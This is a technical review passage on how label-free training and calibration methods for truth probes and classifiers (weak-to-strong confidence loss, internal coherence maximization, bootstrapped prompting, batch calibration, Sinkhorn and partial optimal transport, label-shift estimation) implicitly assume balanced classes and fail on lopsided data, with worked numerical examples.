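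Burns and colleagues enforce balance through the threshold t, which they reset for every batch so that exactly half of the examples lie above it. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a student that leaned toward "true" would train itself to lean further. They acknowledge that their method builds an assumption about the label distribution into training. In a footnote, they explain that they used one half because their classes are balanced, and that in other settings the proportion should be computed from the weak model's predictions.

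The researchers found that this balancing step made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but helped significantly in a few cases. They also tried simpler losses that push probabilities away from 0.5 without hardening them. These losses did badly when the training data were highly imbalanced and when the researchers left out rebalancing.

Burns and colleagues used datasets that fit the balance rule. For multiple-choice questions, they kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped examples until the classes were equal, and they balanced the test sets too. Their results therefore can't show how much a wrong quota hurts performance.

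EleutherAI repeated the experiment with smaller open models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter model. Its researchers processed one example at a time, so they set the threshold to the median of the last 32 predictions. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, a result they consider only weak evidence of a benefit at this scale.

### What the threshold does when 90% of statements are true

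Burns and colleagues used batches of 32, so 16 statements in each batch have to fall below the threshold. If 29 of the statements are true and 3 are false, even a student that ranks every true statement above every false one gives 13 true statements (41% of the batch) the hard label "false".

Once α reaches its full value, the supervisor's labels can't outweigh these labels. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the two loss terms combine into a single cross-entropy against the mixed target (1 − α)w + αh. This target is at most 1 − α when h is 0 and at least α when h is 1. The table gives examples for a supervisor that is fairly confident and correct.

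| Statement | Weak label w | Hardened answer h | Target, α = 0.5 | Target, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, upper half of the batch | 0.8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| True, lower half of the batch | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| False | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A student that fitted these targets exactly would get 19 of the 32 statements right, which is again the highest accuracy possible with an equal quota.

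Whether a real student would do this depends on why some true statements score lower than others. If the student gives all true statements nearly the same score, which ones fall below the threshold in each batch is random. A true statement then gets the hardened answer "true" about 56% of the time (0.5/0.9). Its average target is 0.68 with α = 0.5 and 0.62 with α = 0.75, so the student would still call it true, but with less confidence. The damage is larger if the same kind of statement always falls below the threshold, such as long statements or ones about an unfamiliar subject, because the student can then learn to call that kind false.

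Taking the proportion from the weak model, as the footnote suggests, removes only part of the error. If 90% of the statements in a dataset are true, a weak model that correctly labels 80% of the true statements and 80% of the false ones would label 74% of the dataset true (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A quota of 74% would still force errors on at least 16% of the statements.

### Labels that predict one another

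Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method by which Wen and colleagues had a model choose labels that predict one another, has no supervisor. The score for mutual predictability is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to the labels:

P = Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples).

Uniform labels can score much higher than correct ones. Suppose that after 99 examples labeled "true", the model gives the next "true" a probability of 0.99. A set of 100 "true" labels then scores about −1, while the correct set scores about −16 if the model gives each of its labels a probability of 0.85.

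To prevent this, Wen and colleagues subtract a count I of logical contradictions:

U = αP − I.

For GSM8K, a set of math problems, the rule is that two different answers to the same problem can't both be true. For Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses, the rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true.

Counting contradictions does little on its own to prevent uniform labels. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50. If the 100 statements form 50 contradictory pairs, labelling them all "true" produces 50 contradictions, which the formula counts as 100 because it includes each pair in both orders. The uniform set still scores higher, at about −150 compared with about −813 for the correct set. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U left many contradictions, so they added a repair step. Whenever a new label contradicts an existing one, the algorithm lists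 the consistent ways of labelling the two statements and picks the one with the highest score.

These rules also restrict the ratio of labels, to different degrees. On Alpaca, the two opposite claims get opposite labels, so half of the labels are "true". This balance is correct by construction, as it is for contrast pairs. Wen and colleagues also labelled comparisons to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's answers during training, for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, so that experiment had the same built-in balance. On GSM8K, the rule sets only an upper limit on the share of "true" labels.

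In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026), a set of experiments on simpler substitutes for ICM, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues based the consistency rule for TruthfulQA on the correct labels. Two answers to the same question had to share a label if both were right or both were wrong, and to have different labels otherwise. This rules out uniform labels for any question with both right and wrong answers, but it uses information that a label-free method wouldn't have.

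Without the consistency rules, the search almost always ended with one label for everything on Alpaca, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA. A likely reason is that the model recognizes the concept less well on Alpaca, where models trained on ICM's labels reached only 68.0% accuracy, far below their result on TruthfulQA. If the model gives the best available labels a probability of 0.9 each, 100 of them score −11, but at 0.65 each they score −43, which makes the advantage of uniform labels about four times as large.

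Wen and colleagues list the sizes of their test sets (1,000 examples for TruthfulQA, 2,971 for GSM8K and 933 for Alpaca) but don't report the label ratios. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the GSM8K test set has one right and one wrong answer per problem, so half of its answers are correct. On that set, correct labels gave 78.1% accuracy, about one percentage point more than ICM's labels.

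Balance rules are hardest to build when the classes are most imbalanced. In a search for malicious command sequences, any two sequences can both be safe, so a rule like the one for GSM8K doesn't apply. Comparisons such as "A is more suspicious than B" would restore the balance. But if 1% of sequences are malicious, 98% of random pairs contain two safe ones, so most comparisons would have no meaningful answer.

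### Bootstrapped labels

After follow-up experiments, a researcher on the project wrote in an edit to Wen and colleagues' announcement that mutual predictability might not be what makes ICM work. Shrivastava and colleagues found that two simpler components, logical consistency and bootstrapping, accounted for most of ICM's performance. Bootstrapping uses a model's predictions from one round as its examples in the next.

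Their procedure first has the model label a random subset of the data without any examples. It then puts some of these predictions, half "true" and half "false", in the prompt as examples for labelling another subset, and repeats the process with more examples. With consistency enforced between rounds, this closed 83% to 100% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples.

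The half-and-half draw is a balance rule for the examples in the prompt, not the answers. On a 90/10 dataset, it would not harm a model whose predictions were all correct, because the prompt would contain equal numbers of correctly labelled true and false statements. It does harm a less accurate model. The table shows the share of the prompt's labels that would be correct if the previous round got 80% of true statements and 80% of false ones right.

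| True share | Correct among examples labelled "true" | Correct among examples labelled "false" | Correct labels in a half-and-half prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 75% | 92% | 57% | 75% |
| 90% | 97% | 31% | 64% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 4% | 52% |

Without the balanced draw, 80% of the labels in the prompt would be correct in every row. When 99% of the statements are true, nearly all the examples labeled false in the balanced prompt are true statements that the model got wrong.

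Wrong labels in a prompt do less harm than the last column suggests. When Shrivastava and colleagues assigned the labels at random, half of each kind, the examples still closed 53% to 93% of the gap, probably because they show the model what the task is. But lopsided data remain a problem for bootstrapped prompting, which was among the methods that did poorly in the command-sequence experiment of Canavan and colleagues when nearly all the training sequences were safe.

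### Collapse during fine-tuning

Shrivastava and colleagues also used self-made labels for fine-tuning. The model labelled 512 examples, trained on them, then labelled the next 512, and so on for three passes through the data. With about 2,000 training examples, the best version closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the model before fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on correct labels.

With about 30,000 examples, the results were much worse. Correct labels gave about 10 points more accuracy than before, while self-made labels gave smaller gains or none. Some runs collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes. Each round of labels came from a model that the previous round had changed, so an early bias could grow.

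Generating one fixed set of labels at the start and training only on that eliminated the collapse. A fixed set breaks the loop but loses the improvement between rounds. For one of the methods, which enforces consistency on the model's initial predictions, fixed labels were significantly worse on small training sets. For the others, training on the large set with fixed labels was no better than training on the small one.

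On balanced data, a classifier that always gives the same answer gets 50% accuracy, but so does one that follows an unrelated feature, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. If 90% of the examples are true, a classifier that collapses to always answering "true" would get 90% accuracy, which might look like progress.

ICM showed a similar instability when Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca with the original settings. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished labelling 256 examples. They declined to report the peak, because a user without labels wouldn't know when to stop.

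They state that all of their results hold under idealized conditions, with training sets that are approximately balanced.

### Subtracting the model's average answer

Many classifiers skip training and compare the probabilities that a language model gives to "yes" and "no". These probabilities are often biased toward one word. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced a common correction called contextual calibration. It measures the bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", then divides the probabilities for real inputs by the probabilities for that input. On a news-sorting task with four examples in the prompt, this raised a 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9%.

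However, an empty input can give a misleading estimate of a model's bias toward particular answers. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the model tends to treat them as matching. They instead estimate the bias from real inputs by averaging each answer's log-probability over a batch, then subtract that average. This raised average accuracy over 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% with a smaller version of Google's PaLM 2 and from 75.2% to 81.1% with a larger one.

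If sᵢ is the log-odds of "yes" for question i, the corrected score is sᵢ minus the batch average, so the classifier answers "yes" when sᵢ is above that average. This correction is mean normalization applied to two output numbers instead of thousands of activations.

*Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) proposes a closely related correction called prior matching. It multiplies each answer's probability by a weight and renormalizes, choosing the weights so that the average prediction equals a target distribution, which is uniform by default. For two classes, this is the Sinkhorn balancing worked through earlier, with an exponent of 1. The table compares three corrections on the four statements from that example, whose probabilities of truth were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1.

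| Correction | Lowest probability that still counts as "true" |
|---|---|
| Divide by the average probability | 0.625 |
| Subtract the average log-probability | 0.636 |
| Match an average of one half | 0.691 |

All three raise the threshold because the average prediction is high, and it is high partly because three of the four statements are true.

As with activations, the average log-odds can't distinguish a model's lean toward one answer from an uneven mix of questions. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" average 2 on questions whose answer is "yes" and −2 on those whose answer is "no", with noise of standard deviation 1, and the model may add a constant lean to all of them. The overall average is 1.6 if the model has a lean of 1.6 and the questions are balanced, or if it has no lean and 90% of the answers are "yes". Batch calibration subtracts 1.6 in both cases, which raises accuracy from 82.8%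 to 97.7% in the first and lowers it from 97.7% to 69.0% in the second.

Correcting a probe's outputs is still safer than normalizing activations before training it, because the correction moves only the threshold and a user can undo it.

Some published results fit this account. Batch calibration lowered the larger PaLM 2 model's accuracy by about three points on two paraphrase datasets, MRPC and QQP. Paraphrases make up about two-thirds of the pairs in MRPC and a little over a third in QQP. The smaller model gained on both, presumably because it had a stronger bias to remove. Zhou and colleagues don't attribute the losses to the class ratio, but they found that scaling the average before subtracting it, by a factor chosen with labels, raised the smaller model's accuracy on MRPC from 68.6% to 74.3%. Liusie and colleagues found that uniform prior matching came within a point of the best threshold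 chosen with labels on five datasets but fell 3.2 points short on QQP.

### Correcting the lean on lopsided data

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, address this confusion by computing the average log-probabilities on a small calibration set with equal numbers of each answer, since they expect an unbiased model's averages to be equal only if the dataset is balanced. In the example above, that average would contain only the lean, so subtracting it would give 97.7% accuracy in both cases.

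A balanced calibration set requires labels, though about 100 questions were enough. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the correction raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 59.0% to 87.9%, compared with 85.5% for batch calibration. The two results were close because all the test sets were balanced too, so the experiments don't measure the advantage a balanced calibration set should have on imbalanced data.

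Users also can't easily borrow the correction from a task that has labels. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Transfers succeeded 22% of the time between datasets and 10% of the time between models or between prompt formats.

A finer correction can require a stronger assumption, as cluster normalization does. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) includes a variant of batch calibration that uses a separate average for each value of a known distraction, such as the gender of the person in a biography. Suppose 90% of the answers are "yes" in one group and 10% in the other. With the same scores as before and no lean, accuracy is 97.7% with a single average over both groups, but separate averages lower it to 69.0% in each group.

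Measures of success can also assume balanced classes. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) studies models that write by filling in masked words over several steps and that sometimes give nearly every input the same label. It counts a case as repaired if, after calibration, the share of positive answers is within 30 percentage points of one half. By this measure, a perfect classifier on a dataset with a 90/10 class split would still count as collapsed.

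## Setting, relaxing or estimating the ratio

A user who knows the true share π can build it into most of the constraints described so far. One who knows only that the classes are uneven can loosen the constraint instead, and one who knows a classifier's error rates can work out π from its predictions. A user who knows none of these things can rely only on the classifier's own predictions.

### Entering a known ratio

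People sometimes know the ratio without checking any answers. If every question on a test has four options, one of them correct, then 25% of the options are correct. An audit of last month's records may also give a usable rate for this month's.

Gomes and colleagues proposed replacing the uniform distribution in the entropy penalty with the known ratio, and Assran and colleagues did so in their PMSN experiments. The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters even more for rare classes than in the 90/10 example. If the target is one failure in 1,000 records, the usual form adds a penalty of only 0.001 nats when a classifier never predicts a failure. A correct classifier that is equally confident about every record must be about 99.99% confident to reach a lower loss. The reversed form still prevents collapse.

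In Sinkhorn balancing, the known ratio sets the row totals. The earlier example had four statements, the first three of them true, with probabilities of truth of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The table compares equal totals with the correct ones, using an exponent of 1.

| Row totals ("true", "false") | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before balancing | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
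| 2 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.24 |

The correct totals multiply every statement's odds of being true by about 2.9, while the equal totals multiplied them by 0.45. The third statement, which is true, now has a probability well above one half. The false statement's probability rises to 0.24, but a larger exponent would move it back toward zero.

Contrast-pair probes are harder to adapt to a known class ratio π. Mean normalization removes part of the truth signal along with the effect of the words "yes" and "no". Restoring that part takes more than π, because it also requires the direction of the signal, which the probe is trained to find. The user can still apply π after training by moving the threshold until a share π of the answers are "yes".

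A known, uneven ratio can also determine which end of the probe's direction means "true", which researchers usually decide with labels. If 90% of the answers are "yes" and the probe's direction tracks truth, the scores form one large group and one small group, and the large group must be the "yes" questions. At an even split, the groups are the same size, so the ratio can't be used to identify the "yes" questions.

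### Rare classes and small batches

A correct ratio can still cause errors if training enforces it on each batch. Suppose one record in 1,000 describes a failure, and training uses batches of 256. A batch then has a 77% chance (0.999²⁵⁶) of containing no failures and a 20% chance of containing exactly one.

The correct quota for such a batch is 0.256 of a record. Sinkhorn balancing can assign fractional labels, so it gives about a quarter of a "failure" label to the record that looks most like a failure. In 77% of batches that record is harmless. When the batch does contain a failure, that failure gets only a quarter of a label. The table shows the result for a classifier that ranks every failure above every harmless record.

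| Records balanced together | Expected failures | Groups with no failure | Share of "failure" labels on real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.26 | 77% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 5,120 | 5.1 | 0.6% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 100 | practically none | 96% |

With batches of 256, more than three-quarters of the "failure" labels go to harmless records, even though the ranking is perfect and the ratio is right. The remedy is to balance more records together, since an equal quota would do far worse.

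*SP2OT* (Zhang, Ren and He, 2024) does this for image clustering with a memory buffer of, for example, 5,120 earlier predictions, similar to SwAV's queue, so that small clusters are represented. A truth probe can balance its whole training set at once, but that set may also be too small. If the failure rate is one in 1,000, a set of 2,000 records has a 13.5% chance of containing no failures.

### Quotas that cannot be met

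Sinkhorn balancing reaches its target totals whenever every entry in the table is positive, even if those totals are wrong. A probe's probabilities are never exactly zero, so the procedure converges without any sign of a bad quota.

A class ratio can become impossible to meet when outside information rules out some labels. *SoLar* (2022) trains image classifiers on images that each come with a list of candidate labels, one of which is right. It sets all other labels to zero and uses Sinkhorn balancing to choose among the candidates so that the class totals match an estimated ratio. If only a few images have a certain class on their lists, no assignment can meet a large quota for it, and the procedure diverges.

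The same thing can happen with statements. Suppose logical rules have already marked 80 of 100 statements false, but the quota requires 50 true ones. The other 20 can contribute at most 20 to the "true" row, so each row step multiplies that row by at least 2.5. Each column step then undoes the change, and the row factor grows without limit.

*SoLar* replaces the zeros with 0.00001 and runs the balancing again. The balancing now converges because the excluded labels can absorb the excess, though the objective penalizes this heavily. The method then sets those entries back to zero, which leaves the class below its quota. In the example, it would assign about 30 of the 50 "true" labels to statements already known to be false and then remove them. A user could also treat the divergence as evidence that the ratio is wrong.

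### Loosening the quota

If the ratio is uncertain, a soft penalty can allow unequal classes when the classifier is confident enough. The labels then minimize the cross-entropy plus

λ × KL(label shares, equal shares),

where λ is the strength of the penalty, not the Sinkhorn exponent from earlier.

With two classes, suppose a share m of the statements, more than half, is currently labelled "true". Changing one label to "false" worsens the fit by that statement's log-odds of being true and reduces the penalty by λ × ln(m/(1 − m)). With λ = 1, the change improves the objective exactly when the statement's probability of being true is below m. If 90% of the labels are "true", a statement needs a probability above 0.9 to keep that label. A hard quota changes labels until the classes are equal, regardless of confidence.

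The next table applies this to 100 statements, 90 of them true. It assumes that the classifier gives all true statements the same probability, and it ignores the small smoothing term that Sinkhorn balancing adds.

| Probability given to each true statement | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | Hard equal quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 wrong labels | 0 | 9 | 40 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 10 | 23 | 40 |
| 0.60 | 21 | 30 | 35 | 40 |

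The soft penalty does little harm to a confident classifier, but an unsure one still gets many wrong labels. Classifiers are usually least sure at the start of training, when wrong labels most influence what they learn.

*P2OT* (Zhang, Ren and He, 2024) labels only part of the data at first. It uses partial transport, in which only some of the total weight has to reach the real clusters. A fraction ρ goes to these clusters, and the rest goes to an extra "virtual" cluster at zero transport cost. The transport cost of assigning an image to a real cluster is −ln p, where p is the network's predicted probability for that cluster, so the images that receive labels are mostly those the network is confident about. The fraction ρ starts at 0.1, reaches about 0.36 halfway through training and ends at 1.

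Partial labelling also makes an equal target less harmful. With 90 true statements and 10 false ones, a balanced selection of 20 statements can contain 10 of each, all correctly labelled. Equal targets force no errors as long as the selected fraction ρ is at most twice the share of the smaller class. For a 90/10 split, this limit is 20%, which the schedule passes about a third of the way through training. For a 99/1 split, the limit is 2%, which the schedule exceeds from the start.

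### Results on unequal image collections

Zhang, Ren and He tested each part of the method separately on a vision network pretrained without labels using DINO. They gave every method the correct number of classes. The table shows accuracy averaged over classes, so small classes count as much as large ones. The numbers in the headings are the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest.

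| Rule for cluster sizes | Images that receive labels | CIFAR-100 (100) | ImageNet-R (13) | iNature500 (111) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, clustering of DINO's features | All | 36.6% | 20.5% | 29.8% |
| Upper limit only | Growing share | 3.3% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Exactly equal | All | 28.2% | 18.2% | 24.1% |
| Exactly equal | Confident ones first | 33.4% | 22.2% | 28.5% |
| Soft penalty | All | 35.9% | 22.2% | 26.7% |
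| Soft penalty (P2OT) | Confident ones first | 38.2% | 25.9% | 32.2% |
| Soft penalty and similarity term (SP2OT) | Confident ones first | 39.1% | 27.1% | 34.1% |

Training on all images with an exactly equal quota per class gave worse results than clustering the original features. Loosening the quota and starting with confident images each recovered some of the loss, and together they beat the original features by 1.6 to 5.4 points. On CIFAR-100, P2OT, which combines both changes, still classified only 21.6% of images correctly in the smallest 30% of classes, compared with 45.1% in the largest 30%.

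The rule with only an upper limit collapsed, and Zhang and colleagues explain that it put the images into a single cluster early in training. With two classes, for example, if each may take at most half of the data but only 10% is labeled, one class can take all of the labeled data without reaching its limit.

It is also unclear how far ρ should rise. The quality of the labels, weighted by how much each image counts, stopped improving when ρ reached about 0.15, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that raising it to 1 may be unnecessary. Keeping ρ fixed at 0.1 gave 37.4% on CIFAR-100, close to the full schedule's 38.2%, but 29.9% on iNature500, where the full schedule gave 32.2%.

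The similarity term in SP2OT rewards giving the same label to images whose original features are close together. Zhang and colleagues reduce its influence as training proceeds, because the original features become less useful than the network's own predictions. The similarity term might not help a truth probe, because statements with similar activations often concern the same subject, and a subject usually has both true and false statements.

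*IOCC* (Yin, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a later transport method for short texts, also does not fix the cluster sizes but weakly pulls them toward equality. It reached 87.7% accuracy on news headlines whose largest class is 143 times the size of the smallest, against 83.5% for the best earlier method. Its largest gain, from 53.2% to 60.5%, came on a biomedical dataset with equal classes, so its treatment of class sizes probably explains only part of the improvement. The method also uses correct labels for about 1% of the texts.

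A weaker balance constraint can still help when classes are uneven. Chiaroni and colleagues used labelled images to choose the weight on confidence, and the best weight was higher on Herbarium19, an uneven plant collection, than on a bird collection with nearly equal classes. The marginal term therefore had relatively less influence on the uneven data. But leaving it out entirely lowered accuracy on Herbarium19 from 42.3% to 34.6%, and removing the labels from the objective as well lowered it to 4.0%.

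### Correcting the observed yes-rate

A classifier's yes-rate is usually a biased estimate of π, because some of its "yes" answers are wrong and it misses some true statements. If the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of true statements it calls true, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of false statements it calls true, then

observed yes-rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

Solving for π gives

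π = (observed yes-rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the observed rate is 0.6, the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.2, the estimate is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.57. The same formula would also correct the quota that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues suggested taking from a weak model's predictions. In the earlier example, a weak model with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 called 74% of statements true. The corrected share is (0.74 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9, which is the true share.

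The estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the TPR in the first example is really 0.8, then π is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. When the classifier can barely tell the classes apart, the denominator is small, which magnifies any mistakes.

The estimated rate is much more sensitive to errors in the FPR when the class is rare. Suppose 0.1% of records are failures, the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 2%. The classifier then flags 2.088% of records, nearly all of them harmless. If the user believes the FPR is 1.9%, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the user believes it is 2.1%, the formula gives a negative rate. Measuring an FPR of 2% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,600 records known to be harmless.

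### Borrowing error rates from a labelled reference

The TPR and FPR have to be estimated from labelled examples, which usually come from a different dataset. Applying these rates to new data relies on the label-shift assumption that the classes may become more or less common but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. True statements must then be as easy to recognize in the new data as in the labelled data, and so must false ones.

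*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) turned this into a general method called black-box shift estimation. The method uses a labelled reference set to tabulate how often each class receives each predicted label, then measures how often each label is predicted on the new data. Solving a set of linear equations gives the ratio of each class's share in the new data to its share in the reference set. With two classes, this is the formula above. The classifier may be biased or badly calibrated, but its predictions must depend on the class, because otherwise TPR equals FPR and the formula divides by zero.

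Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) used the probabilities instead of the final answers, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. Their method is a case of expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between guessing hidden labels and updating the quantities that depend on them. Let π₀ be the true share in the reference data. The first step adjusts each probability pᵢ to the current estimate of π:

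pᵢ′ = pᵢ(π/π₀) / [pᵢ(π/π₀) + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − π)/(1 − π₀)].

The second step sets π to the average of the adjusted probabilities. The two steps repeat until π stops changing.

For the classifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, a "yes" on a reference set that is half true means that a statement has a probability of 0.82 of being true, and a "no" means 0.11. On the new data, 60% of statements get a "yes". The estimates start at π = 0.5, rise to 0.535, 0.553, 0.562 and so on, and converge to 0.571, the same value as the correction formula gave.

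EM needs probabilities that are calibrated on the reference data, so that statements with a probability of 0.8 are true 80% of the time. A label-free probe doesn't provide this, since multiplying its weights by ten pushes its probabilities toward 0 or 1 without changing its answers. If all its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the adjustment leaves them almost unchanged, and EM returns a value close to the probe's yes-rate of 0.6.

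Someone who already has a labelled reference set might use it to train a supervised probe instead. The reference set is still useful for a method that cannot learn from a few labels, and its class ratio doesn't have to match the new data. But the label-shift assumption may not hold where people cannot check the answers, because the reference set would have to consist of easier cases, and true statements may be harder to recognize when they are about hard problems. The probe that Canavan and colleagues trained on number comparisons ranked command sequences much better in a large model than in a small one, so its error rates on number comparisons would have been a poor guide to its error rates on command sequences in at least one of the two models.

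### Why unlabelled answers leave the ratio open

The correction formula has one observed number and three unknowns. All the combinations in this table produce a yes-rate of 60%.

| True share π | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 57% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Collecting more unlabelled statements measures the 60% more precisely but doesn't narrow down the rows. Batch calibration faced the same difficulty.

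We can estimate the ratio from the full distribution of a classifier's scores if we assume something about its shape. If the scores of true and false statements each follow a bell curve, and the curves are far enough apart, the sizes of the two humps give the ratio. But the humps could also come from a different feature, such as whether a statement mentions a number, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

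Several classifiers can together determine the ratio if their errors are independent within each class, meaning that once we know whether a statement is true, one classifier's answer gives no further information about another's. Dawid and Skene (1979) used this assumption to estimate the error rates of doctors whose records disagreed, without knowing the correct answers.

Finding π generally takes at least three classifiers, because each classifier's TPR and FPR are unknown too. Two classifiers have five unknowns, but the frequencies of their four joint answers provide only three independent numbers. Three classifiers have seven unknowns and provide seven independent numbers, which is enough to find π as long as each classifier does better or worse than chance. The data fit equally well if "true" and "false" swap places, but assuming that the classifiers are right more often than chance rules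 out the swapped solution. Two classifiers can be enough if they answer questions from two populations with different true shares and keep the same error rates in both, because there are then six unknowns and six independent numbers.

Truth probes are unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose a researcher trains three probes on different layers of one language model, and all three detect only whether a statement mentions a number. They always agree, labeling 60% of statements true and 40% false. Under the independence assumption, the best fit is three perfect probes and a π of 60%. Probes on different models may share errors too, since the models learn from much of the same text. Agreement between probes can therefore make the estimate look certain even when they share a mistake.

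### Ratios taken from the classifier's own guesses

When nothing else is available, a method can estimate the ratio from its own predictions during training. *SoLar* sets its target class totals this way, starting from equal shares. After every pass through the data, it counts how often the network predicts each class and moves the target a small step toward those counts. Early predictions are unreliable and favor the large classes, so the method first trains a network for 100 passes just to get a rough ratio, then restarts the network with that ratio as the target.

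The table shows the results on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 5,000 images and the smallest has 50. Each wrong label had a 50% chance of being on an image's candidate list.

| Class shares at the start of the main training run | Accuracy | Accuracy on the three rarest classes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 64.0% | 39.7% |
| Estimated in a preliminary run | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| True | 74.1% | 47.4% |

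The estimated ratio worked as well as the true one, while starting from equal shares scored 10 points lower. On a version of CIFAR-100, the differences were smaller (50.5%, 53.0% and 54.2%). Candidate lists probably contribute much to these results, because they rule out about half of the wrong labels for each image. A label-free probe has no such lists to correct a biased early estimate.

Without outside information, estimating the ratio from the classifier's own predictions can return the starting value. If a hard quota makes the classifier label 80% of statements "true", updating the quota from those predictions gives 80% again. The same happens with any starting ratio.

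Repeatedly estimating the ratio can also move it away from the correct value. Suppose 70% of statements are true, and a classifier uses the current estimate of the ratio as its prior, labels every statement, and takes the fraction it labeled "true" as the next estimate. The table shows these estimates, starting from one half, for two classifiers whose scores for true and false statements form bell curves of equal width. On balanced data, the stronger classifier would be right 84% of the time and the weaker one 69%.

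| Round | Estimated share, stronger classifier | Estimated share, weaker classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 58% |
| 2 | 70% | 68% |
| 3 | 73% | 81% |
| 4 | 75% | 93% |
| Limit | 76% | 100% |

The weaker classifier comes close to the right answer in the second round, then collapses to answering "true" to everything. Each estimate of the class ratio pushes uncertain statements toward the larger class, and counting them as full members of that class makes its next estimated share even larger. Moving the target slowly, as *SoLar* does, delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

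Averaging calibrated probabilities instead of counting answers prevents the drift, because an uncertain statement then counts only partly toward each class. This is the EM method, and it would converge to 70% for both classifiers. It works because calibration already provides the missing information about error rates.

Canavan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using guessed labels to balance the training set. A weak classifier, such as a language model that simply answers the question, would guess a label for each example. The researcher would then resample the set so that the guessed classes are equally common, and train a label-free method on the result.

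How much it would help depends on the weak classifier's accuracy. The table assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on true and false statements.

| True share before resampling | After resampling, 80% accurate guesses | After resampling, 95% accurate guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 83% | 66% |
| 99% | 98% | 92% |

If the guesses are 80% accurate, resampling hardly changes a set in which 99% of the statements are true, because nearly all the statements labeled false are actually true, as with the bootstrapped prompts. In the simple model of contrast pairs, the variance along the truth direction would rise from 4% to 8% of its value in a balanced set. If 90% of the statements were true, it would rise from 36% to 56%.

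Resampling can also balance features other than truth that the weak classifier relies on. If its guesses depend partly on the length of a statement, short and long statements may become about equally common in the new training set. The variance of length is then close to its maximum, which makes a probe more likely to find length instead of truth. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that their suggestion could have problems when features other than truth are prominent. A researcher could test for this problem on data with known labels by checking whether the trained probe agrees more often with the weak classifier's guesses than with the correct answers.
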